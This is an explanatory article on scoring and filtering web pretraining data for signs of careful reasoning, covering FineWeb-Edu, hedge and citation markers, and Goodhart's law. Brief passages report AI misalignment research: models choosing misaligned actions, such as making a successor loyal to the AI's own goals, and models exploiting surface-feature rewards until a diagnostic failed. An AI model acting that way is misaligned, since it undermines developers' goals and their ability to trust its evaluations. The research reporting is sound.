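# Goodhart's Law and the Signs of Careful Reasoning in Filtered Training Data

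## How web text is scored and filtered before training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of making a large language model. The model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. Developers discard much of the available web text before training. Since about 2024, they have increasingly chosen what to keep by using classifiers, which are small models that give each document a quality score.

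Most of these classifiers score text for educational value. A developer could use the same method to score epistemic virtue, meaning the quality of the reasoning behind a text. This includes matching confidence to the evidence, giving claims real support, and treating opposing views fairly. But a classifier can use only the wording of a text, so it has to rely on markers, which are visible features, such as a "probably" or a footnote, that readers take as signs of an epistemic virtue. Selecting on markers risks the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or systems select on it.

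### One page through the pipeline

Suppose Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007, holds a page from a small builder's website explaining why concrete steps crack in winter. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) describes in unusual detail what happens to such a page next. The paper introduces FineWeb, an open corpus built from 96 of those snapshots.

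Software first extracts the article from the page's code and drops the menus. Then a blocklist removes adult sites, a language detector keeps only English, and other fixed rules remove repetitive text. If a snapshot holds several near-copies of the builder's page, the software keeps only one. The last rules are very superficial. A page fails if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least 67% of them are shorter than 30 characters. The team found these cut-offs by looking for statistics that differed between a better dataset and a worse one. About 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) passed the first rules, and 15 trillion were left at the end.

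The educational filter is the first step that measures whether the builder's page is any good. The team used it to cut FineWeb down to a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu.

The filter starts from a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria, which awards up to five points, one at a time. A page earns the first point for including some basic information on an educational topic, the third for coherent text that introduces key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching at primary or grade-school level. The builder's page would probably earn two points and might earn the third.

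Next, a large language model, called the annotator model, applies the rubric to a sample of documents. In this case, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, scored 460,000 random pages and wrote a short justification before each score. Even at this stage, the team had to correct for a possible bias in the annotator. They told it to concentrate on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers.

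The team then trained a scoring classifier, a small model that takes little compute to run and reproduces the annotator's scores across the whole corpus. They took an existing embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and fitted a linear regression on top of it to 410,000 of Llama's scores. They kept the other 50,000 for checking. They rounded the regression's output to a whole number and discarded every page with a rounded score below 3. The builder's page would stay in the corpus with a score of 2.6 but be discarded with a score of 2.4, probably without ever having been read by a person or scored by Llama.

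About 1.3 trillion tokens passed the filter, a little under 9% of FineWeb. To test the effect of filtering, the team trained two otherwise identical models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, while the one trained on plain FineWeb scored 33%. On ARC, a set of science questions, they scored 57% and 46%. The team chose the filter's threshold in a similar way, by training small models on differently filtered data and comparing the results.

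The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pages, was 82% at the threshold of 3. The team treated Llama's scores as correct when calculating this figure, so it measures how well the small model copies the large one and could be just as high even if Llama's scores were poor.

### Why a small model makes the decision

A small classifier scores the pages because using Llama-3-70B for all of them would take an impractical amount of computing time. Running the classifier over FineWeb took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Its underlying embedding model has 110 million parameters, according to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), which also found that rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style tends to raise its score. Llama-3-70B is more than 600 times larger. If computing time rose in proportion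 to model size, which is a crude assumption, scoring every page with Llama would have taken about 3.8 million hours. That is enough to train about 190 of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which took about 20,000 hours each.

Other developers use the same arrangement. For *Gaperon* (2025), a suite of French and English models, the developers trained a small classifier on 500,000 model-labelled documents, then used it to score 6.5 billion documents in roughly 2,800 GPU hours. Model-based filtering also removes a lot of text that rules let through. In *CuraWeb* (2026), adding a model-based filter to the rules cut the corpus from 34.18 billion documents to 23.29 billion.

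Small models are also limited in how much text they can process at once, which matters more for judging reasoning than for recognizing school subjects. The embedding model behind FineWeb-Edu's classifier has a window of 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words of English. That is enough to tell a chemistry lesson from a shopping page, but too short to fit an essay that states a claim at the top and addresses the best objection two thousand words later.

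### Why filter for reasoning at all

The reasoning in pretraining text matters to a developer only if that text shapes how a model behaves, not just which facts it can reproduce. Tice and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment with one kind of text, writing about AI systems.

The team trained several versions of the same model and gave each one 4,174 questions drawn from articles and textbooks. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned with the intentions of the people in charge and one misaligned. In one example, an AI system has to design its own successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

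| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Language models wrote the added stories, which made up only about 1% of the training text. None of the stories matched the textbook questions, so the drop from 40% to 6% can't come from training on those scenarios.

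Filtering alone improved results on the article questions by 14 points. Tice and colleagues also combined it with upsampling, which here means adding extra copies of the desired kind of document to the training data. In most settings the combination did only marginally better than upsampling alone, and the difference largely disappeared after the later stages of training. They concluded that the gain wasn't worth the trouble of filtering at scale.

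The experiment did not test whether this carries over to reasoning style, such as the use of hedges or sources. Its filter was a keyword blocklist for a topic, with terms such as "Skynet" and "large language models", and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The team also lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds. It is a leap to go from "stories about well-behaved AI make a model pick the well-behaved option" to "carefully argued pages make a careful reasoner". The leap is plausible enough to explain why a developer might want to try. The same results suggest doing so by adding careful documents rather than deleting careless ones, although somebody, or some model, still has to decide which documents are careful.

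### Hedges, citations and steelman formulas

Three families of markers are the obvious candidates for a filter of this sort.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "some evidence suggests". Hedges are easy to count. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a word list for counting them, which contains "might", "perhaps", "unclear" and anything that begins with "seem" or "appear". The matching rules skip a word if "not" or "never" is among the three tokens before it, but the count otherwise involves little grammar.

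The second family is citations, which include footnotes, links, and phrases like "a 2019 review found". The third is the steelman formula. To steelman a view is to put it in its strongest form before disagreeing with it. The formula is a stock phrase that signals the writer is doing this, such as "critics raise a serious point here", but it can appear even when the text never states a serious point.

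Evaluators already count signs of careful reasoning as a stand-in for the reasoning itself, at least for chatbot answers. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes a benchmark for overconfidence in which an automatic rater gives 1.0 to an answer with no hedges and 0.0 to every other answer. The benchmark assumes that a well-calibrated model, one whose confidence matches how often it is right, hedges on contested topics at least 67% of the time. A single "perhaps" anywhere in the answer counts as hedging, whether or not it applies to the doubtful claim.

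For training documents the markers would more likely come in through the rubric. Here is an invented line in the style of FineWeb-Edu's:

> Add 1 point if the extract acknowledges uncertainty, cites sources for its main claims and engages with opposing views.

The line sounds reasonable, but suppose the builder's page contains this sentence: "Water gets into the pores, freezes, expands by about nine per cent and splits the surface." The sentence is correct and explains the mechanism, but read literally, the line would give it no credit because it has no hedge, cites no source and addresses no opposing view. A rival page might read: "Some evidence suggests that freezing may play a role, as a 2019 review found, although critics raise a serious point about poor mixing." This sentence meets every requirement in the line but contains less information about concrete.

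The developer could write a better criterion, such as "Add 1 point if the author's confidence fits the evidence." To apply it, the annotator model would need information about the evidence on frost and concrete for this page, and about the evidence on every other subject for hundreds of thousands of other pages. The scoring classifier, which has 110 million parameters, would then have to reproduce those judgements from a few hundred words of text.

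### What propella-1 annotates

Some published rubrics come closer to measuring epistemic virtue. In *PROPELLA-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) objected that a single quality score combines properties a developer may want to keep separate. They released three small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, that label a document on 18 properties, from length and subject to safety and geographic relevance. Several large models first labelled a varied sample of documents using a rubric of about 8,000 words, and the small models were trained on the results. This is the method used for FineWeb-Edu, with a much longer rubric.

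None of the 18 properties covers hedging, citation or fairness as such. The nearest is "reasoning indicators", which has five levels. For the top level, "analytical", a document should contain multi-step arguments, draw conclusions from evidence and consider "multiple perspectives or variables". These criteria cover part of what a careful reader would want. But the annotator is also told to count cue words such as "because", "therefore" and "hypothesis", and five per thousand tokens are enough to place a document at "explanatory", the second-highest level, or above. At least one real rubric therefore rewards wording directly. Under other lines of the same rubric, however, a bare answer without steps counts as minimal reasoning, and a list of actions counts as reasoning only if logic or evidence connects them.

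"Commercial bias" partly measures fairness, since one of its indicators is whether a text mentions alternatives and drawbacks, but this mostly distinguishes product reviews from advertisements. "Content quality" lists questionable information among the signs of poor work. No property involves opening a cited source to check whether it supports the claim.

Each property is a separate field, so a developer can combine them. Idahl and colleagues have published annotations for more than three billion documents, and anyone could use them to build a rough epistemic filter today by keeping only documents with analytical reasoning and no commercial bias. It is unknown whether this would produce a better model. Idahl and colleagues had not yet trained anything on data filtered this way, which they call the most important next step. They checked the labels by measuring agreement with another model,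 Gemini-3-Pro, on 3,000 documents, and they acknowledge that both models could share the same errors. The finer labels also take more compute. At their fastest rate for the largest model, 10.3 H100 hours per million documents, labeling the 6.5 billion documents of *Gaperon* would take about 67,000 hours instead of 2,800.

No developer seems to have published a corpus filtered on hedging, citation or fair treatment of opposing views, though it's hard to be sure because, as Penedo and colleagues point out, companies often treat their selection methods as trade secrets. The closest published case is probably *Edu-QuRating* (2026), which filters on "Factual Accuracy", "Lesson Engagement" and "Pedagogical Structure". A 4-billion-parameter model scored 322 million documents from a version of FineWeb-Edu in pieces of 512 tokens, and each document received the average score of its pieces. The filter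 kept only the 16.12% of documents that scored above the median on all three criteria. Since about half of all documents score above the median on accuracy by definition, roughly two thirds of those were removed for failing at least one of the other two criteria.

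## Markers of careful reasoning and the reasoning itself

Software can find a marker of careful reasoning because the marker is part of a text's wording. An epistemic virtue is a relation between the text and something outside it, which is not in a scoring classifier's input. For example, a writer's confidence has to fit the evidence, a citation has to fit the source it names, and a summary of an opposing view has to fit what its holders actually think.

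### Confidence that fits the evidence

Readers can check a writer's confidence over many claims by counting how many turn out true. Claims the writer calls "probable" should be true more often than not, and those called "certain" should almost always be true. For a single claim, a reader has to compare the strength of the wording with the strength of the evidence, and a hedge can make the match worse. An article that says smoking "may be linked" to lung cancer is badly calibrated, because researchers established the link decades ago.

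Some hedges also tell the reader little. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls these performed hesitancy and contrasts them with genuine markers, which tie a claim to identifiable evidence or a definite degree of confidence. "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond to targeted therapy" is genuine, because the reader learns what the judgement rests on and could ask for a second biopsy. The statement that the relationship between consciousness and neural activity is "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers" is performed, because the reader learns that the subject is hard but not which part is in doubt or what would settle it.

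This distinction is useful, but it concerns only the form of the hedge. If tumours with that biopsy result almost never respond to the therapy, "may respond" misleads the patient however well the sentence is worded.

### Four questions about a citation

The invented web page on concrete in the previous section mentioned what "a 2019 review found". A reader who wants to know what that citation is worth has four questions to answer, each harder than the last:

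1. Does the source exist? A search in a library catalogue usually settles this.
2. Is it on topic? The title and abstract are normally enough.
3. Does it support the claim? Someone has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the sentence that cites it.
4. Is it good evidence? Someone has to judge the methods and know what other studies found.

A filter that counts citations does not check whether the sources exist, address the topic, support the claim, or rest on good evidence. It counts an invented reference the same as a real one. If a text cites a real review of concrete as evidence that frost damages concrete, the review might be about pigments, conclude that frost did little damage, or blame frost based on a poorly chosen sample of three driveways.

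Medical researchers have studied the third question for years. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) defines a quotation error as a reference that does not support the claim attached to it. It found 46 studies, which together had checked 32,000 quotations or references. The same pair's earlier paper, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error (confidence interval 19.5% to 32.4%). It classed nearly half of the errors as major.

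The error rate depends on how one counts. In *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, Mogull (2017) divided the errors by the number of quotations examined instead of the number of references selected, and arrived at a lower figure than earlier reviews. Mogull also separated factual errors from improper indirect citation, where a writer credits a finding to a paper that merely repeats it. Even on the higher estimate, about three quarters of the quotations were sound, so a citation in a medical journal is still a useful sign. But these reviews cover journals, where editors and referees can object to errors, so ordinary web pages probably do no better.

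### Whether opponents would accept the summary

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a direct test of fairness that doesn't involve looking for phrases. He called it the "ideological Turing test" in a 2011 post for Econlib. A person tries to pass for a believer in a view they reject, as a computer in the original Turing test tries to pass for a human in conversation.

Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman, another economist, who had claimed that liberals can explain conservative arguments but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, proposed a test to measure this. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan called the ability to pass the test "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom", but conceded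 that it was an imperfect criterion, especially for highly idiosyncratic views.

An essay summarizes the opposing view fairly if people who hold that view would accept the summary as their own. A stock phrase introducing a steelman has no bearing on whether they would, and a writer can state their argument perfectly without one.

Researchers had tried something similar long before the test had a name. Econlib recounts a 1972 experiment by Dawes, Singer and Lemons, who asked student "hawks" and "doves" on the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical member of each side would endorse. When other students judged the statements, both sides rejected more of those their opponents had written for them.

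Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, found more mutual understanding. They recruited 600 people in Britain from both sides of disputes over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. A further 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with each reason on a seven-point scale, without knowing which side had written it. An imitation passed if the side it imitated rated it at least as highly as that side's average rating of its own arguments, rounded to the nearest point. The pass rate was 54% on vaccines, about 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* likewise found in an experiment that US partisans can write convincing 100-word statements as the other side.

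Non-vegans gave the vegans' imitations an average of 4.46 out of 7, barely below the 4.49 they gave their own side's arguments, so the modest score doesn't show that the imitations were poor.

Tone can still affect the result. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian blogger who had tried to write as a liberal reported that more readers judged the attempt a failure than a success. The blogger attributed this partly to readers knowing the truth in advance and partly to having left out much of the aggressive rhetoric. Brand and colleagues deleted sarcastic and insulting asides from the imitations before anyone rated them, so their pass rates apply to edited versions of what people wrote.

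Brand and colleagues also point out that a test of mimicry does not show what the mimic believes. This hardly matters for judging a document, since a summary that opponents accept is fair whatever its writer thinks. The bigger obstacle is that the test needs opponents as raters. Brand and colleagues had ten from each side for every argument, on three topics. A developer could ask the annotator model to play the opponent instead, but the result would depend on how accurately the model represents the opponent's view.

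### One claim written four ways

Here is one simple claim, that pasta cooks more slowly high in the mountains, in four invented versions.

| Version | Text | What a reader needs in order to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked and sound | "At 3,000 metres the air pressure is about 70 kilopascals, and steam tables give a boiling point of 90 °C at that pressure, so pasta will probably need a few extra minutes. Cooks who blame the stove have a point, because a weak flame is slower to bring the pot to the boil, but it makes no difference to the temperature of boiling water." | A steam table, and some idea of why the stove might matter |
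| Marked and empty | "Some research suggests that altitude may affect how pasta cooks, although critics of this view raise serious points. The relationship is complex." | Enough attention to ask which research, which critics and which points |
| Blunt and sound | "At 3,000 metres water boils at 90 °C, so pasta cooks more slowly." | The boiling point of water at that height |
| Blunt and wrong | "At 3,000 metres water boils at 110 °C, so pasta cooks more quickly." | The boiling point of water at that height |

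The two blunt versions differ in one number and one word. They have the same length and grammar, sound equally certain, and contain no hedges or sources, so counting markers cannot distinguish them. To tell which is right, a reader needs to know the physics or measure the temperature on a mountain.

The version with the markers of careful reasoning but no reasoning poses a different problem, because it isn't false. Altitude does affect how pasta cooks, and the text claims so little that a fact-checker would find little to correct.

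The sound marked version hedges in the right place. "Probably" applies to the extra minutes, which depend on the pasta, and the boiling point is stated without a hedge because it doesn't need one. The sentence about the stove gives the other side's actual reason before answering it. A grader using the invented rubric line from the previous section could easily give the point to both marked versions and to neither blunt one.

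Most large annotator models can accurately describe how water boils, so they could probably sort these four correctly if prompted to look for substance. Examples with the same pattern are much harder to sort when the number is the setting time of an unusual cement.

### Bakhshi's count of genuine and performed markers

Bakhshi's April 2026 preprint compares how often each kind of hesitancy appears in 225 argumentative essays, 75 each by experts, non-experts and language models. The experts wrote for outlets such as *Aeon*, *The Guardian* and the Cato Institute, and the non-experts for Medium and *Real Life Magazine*. The human essays all predate November 2022, to exclude writing done with AI tools. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the model essays, on questions taken from the expert essays.

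A language model then labelled each sentence of the essays for four kinds of genuine marker: modal verbs such as "might", adverbs such as "probably", phrases that limit a claim to a source or condition, and words that name the type of evidence, such as "we measured". It also looked for two kinds of performed marker, stock phrases about complexity and vague statements such as "It depends on how one defines causation." Finally, it counted uses of ten rhetorical devices, including lists of three and rhetorical questions.

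| Average | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed markers per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Lists of three per essay | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions per essay | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |
| Essays with an open-ended conclusion | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |
| Genuine-to-performed ratio | 0.267 | 0.172 | 0.217 |
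| Form-meaning divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

At these rates, a model essay of average length has about 12 performed markers and an expert essay about 5. The two human groups are almost identical on this measure, which suggests that performed hesitancy isn't simply a sign of inexperience. Eighteen of the 75 model essays ended in unresolved uncertainty, compared with two of the expert essays. This surprised Bakhshi, who had expected models to resolve their arguments. Bakhshi tentatively suggests that models have learned to repeat phrases such as "remains an open question" as a surface pattern.

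The last two rows combine the counts. With *g* for genuine markers per sentence, *p* for performed markers per sentence and *r* for rhetorical devices per sentence, the formulas are:

> Genuine-to-performed ratio = *g* / (*p* + 1)
>
> Form-meaning divergence = (*r* × *p*) / (*g* + 1)

The divergence score is meant to rise when a text combines heavy rhetoric with hollow hesitancy, and to fall when it has genuine markers. Bakhshi added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the 1 is so much larger than the marker densities that they barely affect the denominator. Bakhshi reads a ratio above 1 as meaning that genuine markers outweigh performed ones, but the experts' ratio is only 0.267 even though they used about five times as many genuine markers as performed ones.

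The extra 1 changes the ranking by putting models ahead of non-experts, although the difference between them fell just short of statistical significance. Without it, dividing the averages gives about 5.0 for experts, 3.1 for non-experts and 2.1 for models. The published ratio mostly measures how many genuine markers a text has, so the separate densities are more informative.

A third score measures how evenly the rhetorical devices are spread through an essay, with 1 meaning perfectly even. Bakhshi split each essay into windows of up to 50 words, calculated the entropy of the devices' distribution across them, and divided by the maximum possible, log₂ *K* for *K* windows. Models averaged 0.753 and experts 0.666, which fits the idea that models use these devices whether or not the argument calls for them at that point.

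All of these numbers should be treated with caution. Bakhshi did not establish how well the labelling model agrees with human coders, so some of the differences could come from the labeller. The prompts also told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human writers got no such instructions. Bakhshi thinks the request for honesty probably reduced performed hesitancy, and that ordinary model text would therefore have more of it. The opposite is at least as plausible, because a model told to show uncertainty may well produce phrases that sound uncertain, including at the end of the essay.

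Bakhshi also defines genuine markers by their wording, which is a deeper problem. "Some research suggests that altitude may affect how pasta cooks" contains a modal verb and a word for inference from evidence, so it would count as genuine even if the research did not exist. Bakhshi acknowledges that the scheme measures surface features and leaves the underlying reasoning to be judged by close reading.

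The row on genuine markers may matter most for a corpus filter. A simple filter that counted words such as "may" and "probably" would tend to rank these model essays above those by the human non-experts, whatever the quality of the arguments, because the models used such words more often.

### Credibility signals in scientific review

Scientists have spent more than a decade looking for better signs of sound work than hedges and footnotes. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, examined 23 recent papers that propose detecting such signs automatically. The signs include whether a result holds up on new data, whether it survives changes to the analysis, and whether the researchers preregistered their plan (filed it before collecting data).

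Hullman accepts what she calls integrity filtering, meaning basic checks for plagiarism, fake citations and missing materials. Current AI systems can do much of this, and a paper that fails these checks has a real problem. She objects to epistemic filtering, where software uses detectable signs to decide which work is scientifically valuable. She argues that no known set of signs is both necessary and sufficient for good science.

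Successful replication is a demanding test, but even it can't serve as a general sign of truth, and a word like "perhaps" is even less likely to. A real effect can fail to replicate because the second study is too small or too noisy, and a false effect can replicate repeatedly if every study shares the same fault, such as test questions that leaked into a model's training data. Signs of quality can also conflict. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the Earth-centred one, but at first it was less accurate.

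Hullman also expects authors to shift their effort towards whatever a filter rewards and away from things it can't detect, such as better theory. Putting a human in charge of the final decision doesn't remove the difficulty, because an overworked reviewer is unlikely to work out what a warning flag means if the tool's developers can't explain it. She wants developers to state what each signal is evidence of, which decision it should inform, and when it will mislead.

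Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, describes "inference by false ascent", in which people give an abstract name to a measure built for one concrete purpose, then use the name to justify other uses for which nobody has shown that the measure works. The journal impact factor, for example, began as an aid for librarians choosing which journals to buy. Some people then redescribed it as a measure of "scientific impact", and others used it under that broader name to judge individual articles and researchers.

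Her main example is a set of machine-learning models that predict whether psychology studies will replicate. Their developers trained them on the judgements of replication teams, who considered 39% of the original studies replicated. When researchers instead combined the original and new data, 68% of the studies showed a significant effect in the original direction. The two figures come from the same replication project but measure different things. The developers nevertheless presented their models as predicting "replicability" and as a way to improve confidence in findings.

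A filter for careful writing could have the same problem. Doctors use a hedge in a medical abstract to judge how far to trust one result. If hedges are treated as a sign of "epistemic quality", they become a reason to keep or discard a page on an unrelated subject, such as concrete.

### When imperfect signs are good enough

The best reply to Hullman and Lee is that a filter can be useful even if it misjudges some documents. A developer with billions of pages has to discard most of them, and the realistic alternative to an imperfect sign may be an even cruder one. FineWeb-Edu's imperfect filter still led to better exam scores.

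Lee's own example offers some support. The replication models were right 65% to 78% of the time, compared with about 52% for prediction markets and about 48% for surveys of researchers. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different collections of studies. Critics have also warned that the small training set may have inflated the models' accuracy.

Hullman gives a more precise case in an appendix, where she simulated an ideal reviewer who knows the statistics of 100 psychology replications and must decide whether to flag a study as fragile. Suppose a study is sound if its true effect is large enough, relative to the noise, to give it 80% statistical power. Only about 21% of studies meet that standard, so a reviewer who flags everything is right 79.4% of the time. Knowing whether the original result was statistically significant raises accuracy to 84.3%, and knowing whether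 an exact replication succeeded raises it to 86.2%. With both signals, the reviewer is right 92.5% of the time.

The same two signals don't help a reviewer decide whether the reported effect points in the right direction. The direction is right in 78.3% of cases, and it remains more likely to be right than wrong whatever the signals show, so they never change the reviewer's decision or make it more accurate.

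That is a fair defence of imperfect signs, but it requires someone to work out which question a sign helps to answer. Nobody appears to have made a comparable calculation for hedges, citations or steelman formulas on web pages. Hullman's 92.5% also depends on the assumption that the signals keep the same relation to the truth once reviewers rely on them, but she expects authors to adapt.

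## Why selecting on a marker weakens it

Goodhart's law casts doubt on the assumption behind Hullman's 92.5%. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from Strathern's version.

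*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as any case where optimizing for a proxy destroys its statistical relation to the goal. This is broader than both wordings, which bring to mind people who change their behaviour to hit a target. The paper's basic model has a regulator who cares about a goal, can observe only a proxy, and permits every state of the world in which the proxy reaches a cut-off. A corpus filter fits this model closely, with the developer as the regulator, each page as a state, the marker score as the proxy and the threshold as the cut-off.

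### Four ways for a marker to fail

Regressional Goodhart occurs because no proxy matches its goal exactly. One page may have thirty citations because the writer checked thirty things, and another because a journal expects them. A developer who keeps the pages with the most citations selects for both careful checking and a habit of citing heavily. The chosen pages will be better than average, but by less than their citation counts suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental form of Goodhart's Law because it occurs with every inexact measure.

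Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the usual relation no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, illustrates the regressional form with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone and gets fairly good players, but not the best ones. But the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, an essayist who hedges eight times may well be more careful than one who hedges twice, but the pages with the most hedges per sentence in a web crawl are more likely to be horoscopes, legal disclaimers and advertisements for supplements that "may help support healthy joints" than extraordinarily careful essays.

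This can happen because the developer learned the relation from too narrow a sample, or because a different process produces the extreme cases. A corpus filter could have both problems. A random sample for the annotator model contains few pages with extreme hedge counts, so the scoring classifier has little chance to learn that the trend reverses. Those extreme pages can also be disclaimers, written by people with different aims from those who write essays.

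Regressional and extremal Goodhart occur even when authors don't react to the filter. If every page in the crawl were older than the filter, selecting on citations would still overrate the chosen pages, and a strict enough threshold on hedges would still favour the horoscopes. A developer therefore can't avoid either problem by keeping the rubric secret or by using only old text.

Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene on the proxy. If a developer used a language model to insert hedges and references into rejected pages, the pages' scores would rise but their reasoning wouldn't improve. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes the grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that score chatbot answers, uses the term more loosely. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting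 on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would count that as regressional or extremal, because the developer selects answers without changing them.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims, such as a publisher who learns that the filter admits pages with references and adds a few to their own.

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to counting the regressional form as an instance of Goodhart's law, because it doesn't feel like something Goodhart was talking about and any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. The objection has some force, because Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses, whereas in the regressional form the regularity can survive but deliver less than expected. This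 difference matters to a developer, since a filter that delivers less than expected may still be worth using.

### One thousand pages

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 pages are sound, meaning that their reasoning has the epistemic virtue the developer wants. The marker is a citation, which appears on 60% of the sound pages and 20% of the unsound ones. A filter that keeps only pages with citations retains 180 sound pages and 140 unsound ones, raising the sound share from 30% to 56%. But the filter also discards the 120 sound pages without citations, which are 40% of all the sound pages.

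Now suppose that citations become more common on unsound pages, for whatever reason, while nothing changes on the sound ones.

| Unsound pages with a citation | Pages kept | Sound pages kept | Sound share of the kept pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 320 | 180 | 56% |
| 40% | 460 | 180 | 39% |
| 60% | 600 | 180 | 30% |

At 60%, the filter discards 400 pages and leaves a corpus no sounder than the original. At 80%, the sound share would fall to 24%, and the developer would do better to pick pages at random. The filter discards 40% of the sound pages in every case, even as its benefit disappears.

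The effect of filtering on the share of sound pages depends on the ratio of the citation rate on sound pages to the rate on unsound ones. Before filtering, the odds that a page is sound are 3 to 7. If a citation is three times as common on sound pages, keeping only pages that have one raises the odds to 9 to 7, or a 56% share. If it is equally common on both, the odds stay at 3 to 7.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, derive the same condition for a language model in a simplified setting. They treat the model's answer to a question as a weighted vote among similar training documents, some with the right answer and some with a wrong one. If *p* is the right documents' share of the vote before filtering, *r* the share of right documents the filter keeps, and *w* the share of wrong documents it keeps, then filtering brings the model closer to the correct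 answer by:

> gain = −log( *p* + (1 − *p*) × *w* / *r* )

If sound pages give the right answer, unsound pages give a wrong one, and all pages count equally, the formula reproduces the table. With *p* at 0.3 and *w* / *r* at one third, the bracket is 0.53 and the gain is 0.63. When unsound pages carry the citation as often as sound ones, the bracket is 1 and the gain is zero, and when they carry it more often, the gain is negative. The formula also shows that filtering gains little when most documents were already right.

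Selecting on a marker also makes it useless for telling the remaining pages apart, even when the filter works well. All 320 pages in the filtered corpus have a citation, so having one no longer distinguishes the 180 sound pages from the 140 unsound ones. A developer who checked the result by looking for citations would find them on every page and might conclude that the filter had worked perfectly.

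*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an extreme case of that mistake. The researchers trained legal-reasoning models with a reward that depended only on surface features of their answers. They had also designed a diagnostic score to catch over-reliance on such features. Before training, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, with right and wrong answers across the range. After training, they clustered near 0.99, and almost all the answers were wrong. Accuracy fell on all 16 legal tasks and reached zero on nine. The diagnostic failed because it shared features with the reward, so the paper recommends checks that are structurally independent of what the reward measures. The result doesn't predict how filtering would affect a corpus, because training a model against a reward applies far more pressure than filtering pages, and the models lost accuracy largely because they stopped answering in the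 required format.

### What a stricter threshold does

To model a filter that scores pages on a scale, suppose that a page's score is its virtue plus marker noise, meaning everything else that affects the number of markers. Suppose also that virtue and noise are independent, follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and are centred on zero, so that an average page scores zero. Then:

> expected virtue = score × var(virtue) / (var(virtue) + var(noise))

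The variance, var, measures how much a quantity varies between pages. A page that scores 4 has an expected virtue of 2 if virtue and noise have equal variance, and 1 if the noise has three times the variance of virtue.

The next table shows the model's results when the variances are equal. Scores and virtue are in standard deviations of virtue, and the "best possible" column shows the result for a developer who could observe virtue directly.

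| Pages kept | Average score | Average virtue | Best possible average virtue | Correlation of score and virtue among kept pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top half | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 | 0.30 |

In this model, a stricter filter always raises the average virtue of the selected pages, but it raises their average score twice as fast. The shortfall from the best possible selection grows from about a quarter of a standard deviation to more than three quarters. The correlation between score and virtue also weakens among the selected pages, so within the top 1% the score is little help in telling the better pages from the worse ones.

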